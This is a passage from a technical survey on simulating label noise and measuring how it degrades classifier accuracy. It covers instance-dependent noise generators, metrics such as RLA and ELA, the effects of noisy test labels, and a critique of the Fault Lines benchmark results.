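A popular generator comes from Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Part-dependent Label Noise*. It takes clean images and a target rate τ:

1. For each image, draw a flip rate q from a bell curve centred on τ with a standard deviation of 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1.
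2. For each true class, draw a table of random weights with one column per possible label.
3. Multiply the image's features by the weights for its true class. This gives a score for every label. Discard the score of the true label.
4. Convert the other scores into probabilities that add up to q, and give the true label the probability 1 − q.
5. Draw the observed label from these probabilities.

Step 1 doesn't use the image, so an image's features affect only *which* wrong label it gets, not whether it gets one. With two classes there is only one wrong label, so the procedure reduces to NCAR noise. Two identical images would get the same scores, but q is drawn at random separately for each image. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) nonetheless calls nearly the same procedure strongly instance-dependent, on the grounds that two identical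 images would get identical probabilities.

The name "part-dependent" is also misleading, because the generator doesn't use parts. The name refers to an assumption in Xia and colleagues' method for *correcting* noise. The method assumes that people judge a picture by its parts, so it models the picture's transition matrix as a weighted mixture of one matrix per part.

An image consists of thousands of numbers, so the scores in step 3 usually lie far apart and nearly all of q goes to one wrong label. At flip rates above 50%, that label can become more likely than the right one. *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) warns of this and caps the probability of each wrong label at 0.9 times that of the right one.

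In Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise*, the chance of an error does depend on the image. They define polynomial-margin noise, which can take any form near the boundary but must fade away from it. For true 1s, the condition is

ρ1(x) ≤ a · (1 − p(x))^(1+b) wherever p(x) ≥ 1/2 + t,

with positive constants a and b and a margin t, and the mirror image holds for true 0s. To produce such noise, they start from clean images and a target rate:

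1. Train a network on the clean labels and treat its predicted probabilities as the true posteriors.
2. Draw a new "true" label for each image from these probabilities, so that the network is the Bayes classifier by construction.
3. For each image, calculate the gap g between the probabilities of the two leading classes.
4. Change the leading class to the runner-up with a probability that falls as g grows, such as ½(1 − g²) or 1 − g³.
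5. Multiply all these probabilities by one constant to reach the target rate.

At a gap of 0.5, the first formula gives a flip rate of 37.5% and the second gives 87.5%, before the scaling in step 5. The second can therefore make the wrong label more likely than the right one even well away from the boundary. Zhang and colleagues test overall rates of 35% and 70%. Each image has only one possible wrong label, so at an overall rate of 70%, at least 40% of the images must be more likely to get the wrong label than the right one.

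In *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2021) train a network on the clean data, average its predictions for each image over all rounds of training, and rank the images by the highest average that any wrong class reaches. To get 20% noise, they relabel the top 20% of images, giving each the wrong class that had its highest average. This hits the target rate exactly, but each image is either certain to get a wrong label or certain not to.

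Gu and colleagues simulate the annotators themselves:

1. Split the clean training data into two halves.
2. Train several "rater" models on the first half, with different designs and amounts of training.
3. Use every rater to label the second half.
4. For each example in the second half, keep the label from one rater chosen at random.

The output is the second half of the data with these labels, so only half the training data remains. Less accurate raters produce more noise, and three sets of raters for CIFAR-10 had error rates of 13.0%, 21.7% and 52.4%. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) describes the general case, in which each labeller j has its own function h_j(x) that gives the probability of every label for an example x. With a single labeller, this is ordinary NNAR noise.

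### One dataset, two injections

This example uses ten points from the earlier two-group problem, five from each class. The classifier trained on the clean data gives class 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). The NCAR injection flips each label with a probability of 20%. The NNAR injection uses Nodet and colleagues' formula with θ = 1, which makes the flip chance equal to the probability of the less likely class. These chances also average 20%. Both injections use the same random numbers, and a label flips if the number in its row is below its flip chance.

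| x | True label | NNAR flip chance | Random number | Label after NCAR | Label after NNAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.6 | 0 | 4% | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.2 | 0 | 8% | 0.14 | **1** | 0 |
| −1.0 | 0 | 12% | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.4 | 0 | 31% | 0.26 | 0 | **1** |
| −0.1 | 0 | 45% | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 45% | 0.38 | 1 | **0** |
| 0.4 | 1 | 31% | 0.64 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 12% | 0.92 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 8% | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
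| 1.6 | 1 | 4% | 0.09 | **0** | 1 |

Each injection produces two errors, one per class. A simple algorithm then chooses the cut-off whose predictions differ from the fewest labels. After the NCAR injection, the best cut-off is still between −0.1 and 0.1, and it classifies all ten examples correctly. After the NNAR injection, the best cut-off is between 0.1 and 0.4, so it misclassifies the example at 0.1. This difference comes from the small sample, since with unlimited data the boundary would stay at 0 under both kinds of noise. Other random numbers could have moved the cut-off further or not at all.

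When each label is flipped independently with a fixed probability, the number of errors varies from draw to draw. If each of ten labels has a 20% chance of flipping, exactly two flip in only 30% of draws. In a dataset of 10,000, the share flipped is usually within half a percentage point of 20%, but in a small dataset, flipping a fixed number of labels chosen at random is safer.

### Matching rates and class proportions

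Noise types can be compared fairly only if their overall rates match, but the rate a researcher sets in a generator is often not the overall rate. If a generator redraws a fraction r of the labels at random from all classes, some redrawn labels come out unchanged, so the true rate is lower than r. Xia and colleagues' generator can produce more noise than the set rate, because it draws flip rates from a bell curve cut off at 0, and removing the low values raises the average. If the uncut curve has a mean of 10%, the average flip rate is 12.9%.

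The gap between the stated noise rate and the overall rate is largest when noise is confined to a subgroup. Jackson and colleagues apply a noise rate of 30% within a subgroup but report an overall rate of only 5.7% to 10%, depending on the dataset, which is 30% of the subgroup's share of the data. In the hypertension data, only poor people who have the condition can be mislabeled, so the overall rate would be even lower if the 30% chance of a flip applied only to them. Comparing such a result with one from 30% random noise would involve datasets with very different numbers of wrong labels.

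Gu and colleagues measure the error rate of their simulated annotators and inject uniform noise at the same rate. They also tabulate the annotators' confusions by class and use the table as a transition matrix for class-dependent noise. If a classifier deteriorates differently on the class-dependent dataset than on the annotators' labels, the difference can only come from chance or from how the annotators' errors relate to the features. *Generation and Analysis of Feature-Dependent Pseudo Noise for Training Deep Neural Networks* (Kamabattula, Musini and colleagues, 2021) builds a similar control. It takes wrong labels from a network's predictions during training, then generates a randomised version with the same noise distribution.

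Two datasets with the same noise rate can differ in their class proportions. Suppose 10% of examples belong to class 1 and the rest to class 0. With 20% NCAR noise, 26% of the labels are 1s, and more than two thirds of those are wrong. Swapping labels between neighbours keeps the share of 1s at 10%, because each swap that introduces errors changes one true 1 to a 0 and one true 0 to a 1. Making 20% of all labels wrong this way would mean mislabelling every true 1.

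For two classes, Ponti and colleagues flip labels independently to simulate NCAR noise and swap them to simulate NNAR noise. On unbalanced data, a difference between the two could therefore come from the class proportions as much as from where the errors fall. For NCAR noise with more than two classes, they exchange labels within limits that keep the classes ranked in the same order by size.

### Validation data and repeated draws

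Most algorithms have settings, such as the number of neighbours or the length of training, that researchers choose by testing on held-out validation data. If the validation labels are clean, that choice relies on information that is seldom available in practice. Xia and colleagues therefore set aside 10% of the noisy training examples for validation, and Gu and colleagues also validate on noisy labels. Both groups keep the test labels clean.

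With enough examples, validation data with NCAR noise still show which classifier is best. This isn't necessarily true when the errors depend on the features, because a classifier can learn to reproduce such errors. In one experiment in *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning*, 35% of the training and validation labels for pictures of clothing were wrong. Under uniform noise, the network scored 58% on the noisy validation set and 89% on the clean test set. Under feature-dependent noise, it scored 83% on the validation set and 76% on the test set, so the more harmful noise had the higher validation score.

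Jackson and colleagues reused settings that an earlier benchmark had optimised for most of their models. They warn that noisy or limited validation data could widen the gap between models that need careful tuning and models that don't.

Each injection of noise is one draw from many possible ones. Xia and colleagues repeat each experiment five times, and Zhang and colleagues three times. On CIFAR-10 with 70% noise of the ½(1 − g²) kind, Zhang and colleagues' own method averaged 42.7% accuracy and ordinary training 42.0%, with standard deviations of about 2 points, so three runs can't show which is better.

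Repeating an experiment with only a new network initialization shows how much the results vary with training, but not how much they vary with the noise. In Xia and colleagues' generator, random weights determine which wrong label each kind of image tends to get, so a fair repeat has to redraw those weights too. De Vries and Thierens (2024), in *Learning with Confidence*, add the noise first and then make 250 random splits into training and test data, which averages out variation from the split more thoroughly than variation from the noise.

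### When the generator resembles the classifier under test

Many NNAR generators use a classifier to determine which examples are hard, which makes the test partly circular if the classifier under test is similar. Chen and colleagues use the same network design and training settings to generate the noise and to measure its effect. They state that each wrong label is the class that the network most easily confuses with the true one, so the noise is matched to that network's weaknesses. A different kind of classifier, which has difficulty with other examples, might lose less accuracy on the same labels without being more robust in general.

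Circularity can also favour a correction method when the simulated noise is built from the same quantities the method uses. Chen and colleagues' method averages a network's predictions during training, and their generator uses the same kind of average to pick which labels to corrupt. Zhang and colleagues' generator flips labels where the network gives its top two classes nearly equal scores, and their method corrects a label when the network strongly prefers another class. Each method may work well on other noise too, but these tests can't show that.

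De Vries and Thierens replace the labels in real datasets with a model's predictions, so that they know the true labels exactly. In their noise experiments that model is a random forest, a vote among many decision trees. These labels can favour random forests, which are also among the classifiers they test.

Gu and colleagues reduce the problem by using raters with several different designs and training them on data that the tested model never sees. A simpler precaution is to generate the noise with one family of classifiers and test another, then swap them. If the classifiers' ranking changes, the ranking depends on the generator. Oyen and colleagues avoid the problem altogether by using simulated data with a known posterior, but such data are less realistic.

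### Why many studies stop at NCAR and NAR

Eisenbürger and colleagues leave out NNAR noise because it is complex to generate and because they want results comparable with other studies. De Vries and Thierens leave it out because there are so many ways to model it. By contrast, simulating NCAR or NAR noise takes only a table of probabilities and a random number generator, and can be done at any noise rate. Chen and colleagues say this convenience partly explains the rapid progress on class-dependent noise.

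Another reason lies in the methods under test, many of which correct for label noise by estimating the transition matrix. *Rethinking the Value of Labels for Instance-Dependent Label Noise Learning* (Deng, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) explains that most of them assume errors unrelated to the features because noisy data alone don't determine a matrix that varies with the features. Suppose pictures that certainly show cranes are labelled "heron" 30% of the time. This gives the error rate for all cranes under NAR noise, but only for pictures like these under NNAR noise.

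This makes NNAR noise hard to correct, but researchers can still inject it because they know every flip rate when they add the errors themselves. They therefore have a reason to leave NNAR noise out when they design correction methods, but can still include it in robustness tests.

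## How the loss of performance is measured

Because each injection is a random draw, a single comparison of clean and noisy training can mislead. What researchers want to know is the expected deterioration, the average loss over all the noise draws and training runs that a given type and rate of noise could produce:

expected deterioration = E[A0 − Aε].

According to *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), most studies of robustness measure accuracy on clean, unseen examples. A0 is this clean accuracy after training on clean labels, and Aε is the clean accuracy after training at noise rate ε.

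### Estimating the expected deterioration

*Noisy Data in Data Mining*, an online guide from the research group SCI2S, describes a common procedure. Researchers add noise to a copy of the dataset, then split the original and the copy into the same five parts. They train a classifier on four parts of the noisy copy and test it on the fifth part of the original, repeating this until each part has been the test set. Training on the same four parts of the original gives the clean score for the same test cases.

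Suppose five such pairs have losses of 2.1, 3.4, 2.6, 4.0 and 2.9 points. Their mean is 3.0 and their standard deviation is 0.73, so the standard error is 0.73/√5 = 0.33. With only five values, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side of the mean, from 2.1 to 3.9 points. The true interval is probably wider, because any two training sets share three quarters of their examples, so the five losses are not independent.

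The spread comes partly from the noise and partly from the training. With K noise draws and J training runs on each, the variance of the estimated loss is

σ²(noise)/K + σ²(training)/(K · J).

Suppose the measured drop in performance has a standard deviation of 2 points across noise draws and 1 point across training runs on the same draw, and there is time for 20 runs. Twenty draws with one run each give a standard error of 0.5 points, while two draws with ten runs each give 1.4. It is therefore better to use a new noise draw for each run.

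More training runs don't remove the uncertainty that comes from a small test set. Suppose a classifier gets 85% of 1,000 test cases right after clean training and 82% after noisy training. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 3-point loss has a standard error of 1.7 points. But both classifiers were tested on the same cases, so the standard error should be based on the cases that only one of them got right. If noisy training turned 50 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones, there are 70 such cases, and the standard error is 0.8 points.

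### The curve of accuracy against noise rate

Repeating the estimate at several noise rates gives a curve of mean clean accuracy against noise rate. The curve is smoother if each example keeps the same random number at every rate, so that a label that is wrong at 10% noise is still wrong at 20%.

Pellegrino, Zhao and Fieguth, in *The Effects of Label Errors in Training Data on Model Performance*, plotted such a curve for a small neural network on the MNIST digits. Under NCAR noise, accuracy stayed above 95% until close to 90% of the training labels were wrong, then collapsed. With only six of the digits, it collapsed at 83% wrong labels, and with two digits at 50%, as the formula for tipping points predicts.

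Curves for different classifiers can cross, so the best classifier at one noise rate may not be the best at another. Le Baher, Lemaire and Trinquart (2020), in *On the intrinsic robustness to noise of some leading classifiers*, trained 42,000 models under NCAR noise, one for each combination of 14 datasets, ten algorithms, 12 noise levels and 25 splits. Random forests did very well on clean labels but were among the worst on noisy ones. Le Baher and colleagues recommend random forests only when the labels are trusted, and otherwise prefer Khiops, a form of naive Bayes developed at their laboratory.

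Le Baher and colleagues set each noise level, shown on the horizontal axis, as a multiple of the smaller class's share of the data. A level of 0.5 means 12.5% wrong labels if that class makes up 25% of the data, but only 0.9% in their truck dataset, where it makes up 1.8%. All the algorithms looked stable on the truck data, but this is weaker evidence of robustness because even a level of 1.0 changed only 1.8% of the labels.

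### Three scores for the same loss

A table of many classifiers and datasets has no room for curves, so researchers often reduce each comparison to one number. The simplest is the absolute drop, A0 − Aε. The relative loss of accuracy (RLA) divides the drop by the starting accuracy:

RLA = (A0 − Aε) / A0.

Sáez, Luengo and Herrera (2015), in *Evaluating the classifier behavior with noisy data considering performance and robustness*, proposed the equalized loss of accuracy (ELA), which also counts how good the classifier was to begin with. With accuracies in percent,

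ELA = (100 − Aε) / A0 = RLA + (100 − A0) / A0.

The last term is the ELA at zero added noise, so a classifier with a poor start keeps a penalty even if noise does it no harm. Lower is better for all three scores. Here they are for two invented classifiers, P and Q:

| Noise rate | Classifier | A0 | Aε | Drop | RLA | ELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | P | 95% | 86% | 9 | 0.095 | 0.147 |
| 20% | Q | 76% | 68% | 8 | 0.105 | 0.421 |
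| 40% | P | 95% | 77% | 18 | 0.189 | 0.242 |
| 40% | Q | 76% | 64% | 12 | 0.158 | 0.474 |

At 20% noise, Q has the smaller drop in accuracy, but P has the smaller relative loss of accuracy (RLA). At 40%, Q has both the smaller drop and the smaller RLA. P has the smaller equalized loss of accuracy (ELA) at both noise levels, and it is the more accurate classifier throughout.

Sáez and colleagues object to RLA because it favors classifiers that have little accuracy to lose. On two balanced classes, random guessing gets 50% right at any noise rate, so its RLA is a perfect 0. Le Baher and colleagues ran into a milder form of this problem when they divided each noisy score by the clean one, a ratio that equals 1 − RLA when the score is accuracy. Boosted trees with the unhinged loss looked very stable by this ratio, but other methods performed much better in most of the experiments.

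To compare the scores on real data, Sáez and colleagues trained a decision tree and a support vector machine on 32 datasets, with and without 10% NCAR noise. On 13 of them, the classifier with the better RLA had the worse ELA. On a vowel recognition dataset, for example, the tree fell from 78.6% to 74.9% and the support vector machine from 99.3% to 87.1%. The tree has the better RLA, although it is 12 points less accurate on the noisy data.

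However, ELA adds little in their results, because on all 32 datasets the classifier with the better ELA also has the higher accuracy after noisy training. When the two criteria disagree, the classifier with the better ELA can be the one that loses far more accuracy and ends up less accurate. For example, a classifier that falls from 95% to 79% has an ELA of 0.221, which is lower, and therefore better, than the 0.224 of a classifier that falls from 85% to 81%.

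An older score, by Kharin and Zhuk, subtracts the Bayes error from the error after noisy training and divides the difference by the Bayes error. In the two-group example, one-sided noise at a rate of 20% raised the error from the Bayes error of 15.9% to 22.9%, which gives a score of (22.9 − 15.9)/15.9 = 0.44. The Bayes error is a sensible reference point, but hardly anyone knows it outside simulated data.

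A paper that reports both A0 and Aε lets readers calculate any of these scores, but none of them can replace the two accuracies. Someone choosing a classifier for data with about 20% wrong labels needs Aε at that rate, while someone studying how noise affects a method needs the drop in accuracy.

### The sigmoid rule

Mirylenka, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2016), in *On classifier behavior in the presence of mislabeling noise*, summarize the whole curve instead of one point on it. Their "sigmoid rule" holds that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as the labels get cleaner. The horizontal axis is a signal-to-noise ratio computed from the number of correct labels S and wrong labels N:

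Z = ln(1 + S) − ln(1 + N).

With 1,000 training examples, Z is 6.9 when every label is right, 2.2 at 10% noise, 1.4 at 20% and 0 at 50%. The expected accuracy is

f(Z) = m + (M − m) / (1 + b · e^(−c(Z − d))).

Here m is the lowest accuracy, M is the highest, and c sets how steeply the curve rises between them. The parameters b and d only shift the curve sideways, placing its midpoint at Z = d + (ln b)/c. Many pairs of b and d give the same midpoint, so neither value is meaningful on its own.

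With 1,000 examples, a classifier with m = 10%, M = 90%, c = 2 and a midpoint at Z = 0 has an accuracy of 89% at 10% noise, 85% at 20%, 65% at 40% and 50% at 50%. Mirylenka and colleagues define the "active" range as the part of the curve between 5% and 95% of the way from m to M. Its width in Z is 2 ln(19)/c, or about 5.9/c. Here the active range runs from about 19% to 81% noise, so reducing the noise below 19% would improve the classifier's accuracy little.

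Mirylenka and colleagues fitted the curve to five standard classifiers on 24 datasets, ten of them artificial, and to three sequence models on 18 more. For the standard classifiers, they mislabelled 0% to 95% of the training examples in steps of 5 percentage points and tested on clean labels. The curve fitted well, and for a sequence model on one robot-navigation dataset, the fitted and measured accuracies had a correlation above 0.99. However, almost any flexible S-shaped curve would fit falling accuracy well.

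Mirylenka and colleagues then tried to predict the parameters from properties of the dataset. Datasets with more classes tended to have a gentler slope, which is consistent with uniform noise having a higher tipping point when there are more classes. But the predictions were rough, with a typical error in M of 19 percentage points for the standard classifiers, even using the better of two regression methods. They concede that their results are not precise enough to predict how a specific algorithm will perform.

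The rule assumes that, on average, cleaner data never hurts. That isn't always true, since Lachenbruch's simulations and the proof by Cannings and colleagues both include cases where label errors help. The decision tree of Sáez and colleagues also did better with 10% noise on seven of the 32 datasets, but by at most 1.2 points, which could be chance. The assumption seems reasonable for random errors, but less so for errors that make the boundary clearer.

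The axis also doesn't show which labels are wrong. Two noise types with the same rate have the same Z, so each needs its own fitted curve. Even when every label is correct, Z depends on the size of the dataset. It is 6.9 for 1,000 labels and 9.2 for 10,000.

### When the test labels are noisy too

So far, the test labels have been clean. *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (2024) recommends testing on trusted labels whenever possible, but such labels are often too expensive.

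Suppose the test labels have NCAR noise at rate ε and the classifier's clean accuracy is A. If there are two classes and the classifier's errors are independent of the label errors, the earlier relation between clean and noisy error gives, in terms of accuracy,

noisy accuracy = ε + (1 − 2ε) · A.

When 10% of the test labels in a two-class problem are flipped at random, a classifier with a clean accuracy of 90% scores 82%, one with a clean accuracy of 80% scores 74%, and a perfect one scores 90%. With ten classes, wrong predictions rarely match wrong labels, so the first classifier would score 81.1%.

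If the rate is known, we can undo the effect for two classes:

A = (noisy accuracy − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

With noisy test labels, the measured loss in accuracy is the true loss multiplied by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the probability that a label is flipped. If ε is 0.1, a true loss of 10 points is measured as 8. Dividing by 0.8 restores the 10 points but also magnifies the sampling error.

Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, found that surprisingly few noisy test labels can be as useful as one clean label. At 10% noise, the formulas above give about 2.6 noisy labels per clean label for a classifier that is right 90% of the time, but 15 for one that is right 99% of the time, so noisy labels are an inefficient way to test very accurate classifiers. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, derives a range of plausible values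 for accuracy and several other scores, but this too requires knowing how often the labellers make each kind of mistake.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, extend part of this to NAR noise. They prove that if a perfect classifier exists and the right label is more common in every class than any single wrong one, that classifier has the highest accuracy on noisy labels, 1 − ε. They conclude that a noisy validation set is reliable for choosing between models.

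The theorem concerns the best possible classifier, and noisy labels can still rank two imperfect ones in the wrong order. Suppose two classes are equally common and 40% of the true 1s are labeled 0. One classifier misclassifies 10% of the true 1s and none of the true 0s, so its clean accuracy is 95%. Another misclassifies 8% of the true 0s and none of the true 1s, so its clean accuracy is 96%. On the noisy labels, the first scores 79% and the second 76%. Mistakes on true 1s lower the noisy score only slightly because 40% of those examples carry the same wrong label.

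### When the classifier repeats the label errors

The correction for NCAR noise needs the classifier's errors to be independent of the label errors. To see what happens otherwise, let e be the classifier's clean error and let j be the share of test cases on which the classifier and the label are both wrong. With two classes,

noisy accuracy = 1 − e − ε + 2j.

If a binary classifier is wrong on 10% of test cases and 10% of the test labels are wrong, its true accuracy is 90%, but its accuracy against the noisy labels depends on how often the two kinds of error coincide. If they never coincide, the noisy accuracy is 80%. If they are independent, they coincide on 1% of cases and the noisy accuracy is 82%. If they coincide on 5% of cases, the noisy accuracy is 90%, and the correction that assumes independence raises it to 100%. If they always coincide, the noisy accuracy is 100%, and the correction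 gives an impossible 112.5%.

*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) warns that noisy validation labels can make a model look worse than it is. The formula shows that they can also make it look better. With two classes, the noisy score is higher than the clean one whenever the classifier repeats more than half of the label errors.

Errors are likely to coincide when the training and test labels come from the same source and that source errs systematically. For example, Cormack and Kołcz report in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that labels from users or outside reviewers have higher error rates than the best spam filters, even filters trained on labels from the same source. They consider such labels appropriate for training a filter but problematic for evaluating one.

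Researchers can measure the overlap directly if someone has rechecked a sample of the labels. *AlleNoise* (2024), a text-classification benchmark with real label errors, reports how often a model's answer matches the wrong label on held-out examples. A high match rate means that the model has learned a pattern in the errors, because it cannot have memorized labels it never saw. *AlleNoise* also reports accuracy separately for examples with right and wrong labels.

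### Label errors in benchmark test sets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined the test data of ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged labels that disagreed with a model's predictions, and five online workers checked each flagged label, or each of a random sample in the largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five accepted it. The error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches, and averaged 3.3%.

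These figures are lower bounds, since the workers saw only the labels that the algorithm had flagged. Experts reviewed a sample of the unflagged ImageNet labels and found problems in 16%, which would bring the dataset's total close to 20%. In more than half of these cases, though, the picture showed two things and both labels fit.

Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on ImageNet. Removing the wrong labels hardly changed the overall ranking, but on only the images with a clear correction, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network, came first on the original labels but 29th on the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers suspect that large models learn the systematic errors in a dataset.

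Part of the reversal is automatic, because no answer can match both a wrong label and its correction. A model that does well on one set of labels therefore tends to do badly on the other. The larger models' tendency to match the wrong labels is still notable, but Northcutt and colleagues could not say whether the models had picked up the errors in training or through the choice of settings.

How much this matters depends on how common such pictures are. They made up 2.9% of the ImageNet test data in the comparison. Northcutt and colleagues raised that share by removing correctly labelled pictures at random. At 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, although ResNet-50 would still have scored higher on the original ones.

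### Damage that accuracy does not reveal

Even with perfect test labels, accuracy can miss much of the harm, above all when one class is rare. The earlier example from Cannings and colleagues, in which 90% of cases belonged to class 0, shows how much depends on the score. These are the results for linear discriminant analysis with unlimited data:

| Score | Clean labels | 30% NCAR noise |
|---|---|---|
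| Accuracy | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.1% | 57.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class. Cohen's kappa measures how far the classifier's agreement with the true labels exceeds chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the classifier gives a random example whose true label is 1 a higher score than a random example whose true label is 0.

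Accuracy barely changes when the classifier misses more of the true 1s, while balanced accuracy and kappa fall sharply. AUC stays the same because the noise moved the cut-off but didn't change the order of the cases. The loss therefore affects anyone who uses the classifier's decisions, and a better cut-off would repair it.

NNAR noise can instead lower the AUC without changing accuracy. In the two-group example, flipping 40% of the labels beyond x = 2 makes only 3% of all labels wrong and leaves the ideal classifier's accuracy at 84.1%, but it changes the ranking, which lowers the AUC from 0.92 to 0.90. This change would matter to a hospital that treats the highest-scoring patients first.

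Le Baher and colleagues report balanced accuracy, kappa and AUC for this reason. The medical review suggests keeping the share of positive cases the same after injecting noise. But when the classes differ in size, this requires a higher flip rate in the smaller class, which turns NCAR noise into NAR noise.

Noise can also distort a classifier's probabilities without making its decisions wrong. Pellegrino and colleagues tracked the cross-entropy loss on their digits. This loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives the true class, and it rose steadily with the noise rate while accuracy barely changed. With 50% uniform noise, a network that learned the noisy posterior exactly would give the true class a probability of only 50%, even for digits it would classify with near certainty without the noise. Its answers would be the same, but anyone relying on its confidence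 would be misled.

An average over all test cases can also hide a loss in one group. If a group makes up 5% of the cases and its accuracy falls by 20 points, overall accuracy falls by only 1 point. Separate scores for each group would show the loss if the test set is large enough. In a test set of 1,000 cases, the group would have only 50, and an accuracy of 70% measured on 50 cases has a standard error of 6.5 points.

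## What experiments find when the noise types are compared

Jackson and colleagues built *Fault Lines* to compare patterns of label error across many datasets and classifiers. The benchmark has 15 tables of 2,220 to 4 million rows, and every task has two classes, such as whether a patient has sepsis or a borrower will repay. Jackson and colleagues define six noise strategies and run 22 classifiers, but they test only two of the strategies in depth. These are NCAR noise and a mixture they call biased noise, which flips labels mostly in one direction and only within one group.

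### NCAR noise on 15 tables

The table below gives the average accuracy and AUC of eight classifiers under NCAR noise, in percent. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks cases, and 50 is chance level. CatBoost and Robust-GBDT are boosted decision trees. ResNet, MLP and FT Transformer are neural networks, and FT Transformer uses the attention mechanism used in language models. MixUp trains on blends of pairs of examples, and Group DRO minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss.

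| Classifier | Accuracy, no added noise | Accuracy, 10–20% noise | Accuracy, 30–40% noise | AUC, no added noise | AUC, 10–20% noise | AUC, 30–40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-GBDT | 85.35 | 84.91 | 84.26 | 82.96 | 81.38 | 78.97 |
| CatBoost | 85.06 | 84.88 | 83.61 | 83.95 | 81.92 | 78.77 |
| FT Transformer | 85.05 | 85.02 | 84.01 | 82.44 | 81.08 | 80.98 |
| ResNet | 83.77 | 83.41 | 81.98 | 80.95 | 80.02 | 76.93 |
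| Support vector machine | 83.43 | 81.15 | 78.11 | 78.26 | 76.39 | 71.83 |
| MLP | 83.24 | 83.04 | 82.16 | 78.16 | 76.64 | 73.94 |
| Group DRO | 82.02 | 80.51 | 78.31 | 78.49 | 76.14 | 70.62 |
| MixUp | 77.11 | 75.74 | 73.51 | 77.13 | 75.12 | 72.74 |

The averages leave out two datasets for FT Transformer and six for Group DRO and MixUp, so small differences between rows mean little.

At 30–40% noise, CatBoost lost 1.5 points of accuracy but 5.2 points of AUC. Rare classes probably explain much of this difference. In the sepsis data, only about 1% of patients have the condition, so a classifier that always answers "no sepsis" is about 99% accurate however bad its training labels are. Consistent with this explanation, ResNet, CatBoost and FT Transformer tended to lose more accuracy on balanced datasets, although the correlations were not significant.

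In theory, NCAR noise doesn't change how the ideal classifier ranks cases. The lost AUC must therefore come from imperfect learning, since the ranking gets harder to learn as the noise weakens the signal.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that the leading models are robust to NCAR noise of up to 40%, partly because an analysis of variance found no significant loss (p = 0.670). But the test they describe treats the scores at each noise level as separate groups, and accuracy varies far more between datasets than between the clean and noisy versions of the same dataset. If accuracy fell by exactly 3 points on each of 15 datasets, and the standard deviation across datasets were 10 points, comparing the clean and noisy scores as separate groups would give a p-value of about 0.4. A paired test would detect the loss. The table is better evidence than the p-value, and it shows a small loss of accuracy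 and a moderate loss of AUC.

At 50% noise, performance did fall significantly, as the tipping point for two classes predicts.

### Errors confined to one group

Jackson and colleagues created the biased noise by applying a noise rate of 30% to one group in each dataset, which made about 7% of all labels wrong. This lowered ResNet's AUC by 4.4% on average, while NCAR noise lowered it by 1.1% at rates of 10–20% and by 5.0% at 30–40%. Errors concentrated in one group thus lowered AUC nearly as much as several times as many scattered errors.

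In the sepsis data, for example, the chosen group is the 19% of patients with a high heart rate, and most flips turn "no sepsis" into "sepsis". The errors make up 5.7% of all labels, while real cases make up only about 1%, so more than four in five recorded cases are false. NCAR noise at the same rate would create almost as many false cases, but it would spread them over all patients and preserve the ideal ranking.

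Here nearly all the false cases have a high heart rate. A patient with a high heart rate and a 1% chance of sepsis now has about a 31% chance of being labelled a case, while a patient with a normal heart rate and a 20% chance of sepsis still has a 20% chance. A classifier that learns these labels well will rank the two patients in the wrong order. Sepsis was one of the datasets on which ResNet's AUC clearly dropped.

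Jackson and colleagues also say that biased noise does more damage than NCAR noise at the same overall rate. The only evidence they show is one curve, for CatBoost on the hypertension data. The sepsis example makes the claim plausible in general, but one model on one dataset can't establish it.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of the features from the effect of the class. In the hypertension data, only poor people with hypertension get wrong labels, so the errors depend on both. A useful control would mislabel the same number of people with hypertension, chosen regardless of income, which is NAR noise. If CatBoost did just as badly on that version, the cause would be that every error labels someone with hypertension as not having it, and poverty would matter little.

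The more complex strategies have a similar problem, because they affect very different numbers of people. Noise that requires two conditions together barely affected overall performance, while noise that requires either of two conditions reduced accuracy on the income data by about 4%. In the college data, both conditions hold for only 6.5% of the rows, so even flipping 40% of those labels makes only 2.6% of all labels wrong. In the income data, at least one condition holds for 69% of the rows.

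### Does the ranking of models change?

According to Jackson and colleagues, boosted trees are steadier under NCAR noise, but FT Transformer can do better under biased noise. FT Transformer reached a higher best AUC than XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, on 10 of 13 datasets with biased noise, and its average loss of AUC was a third smaller.

Their figures make this reversal doubtful. In the NCAR table, FT Transformer loses 1.5 points of AUC at the highest noise rates, compared with 5.2 for CatBoost and 4.0 for Robust-GBDT. The two missing datasets may account for part of the gap, but the table contains no evidence that boosted trees are more robust.

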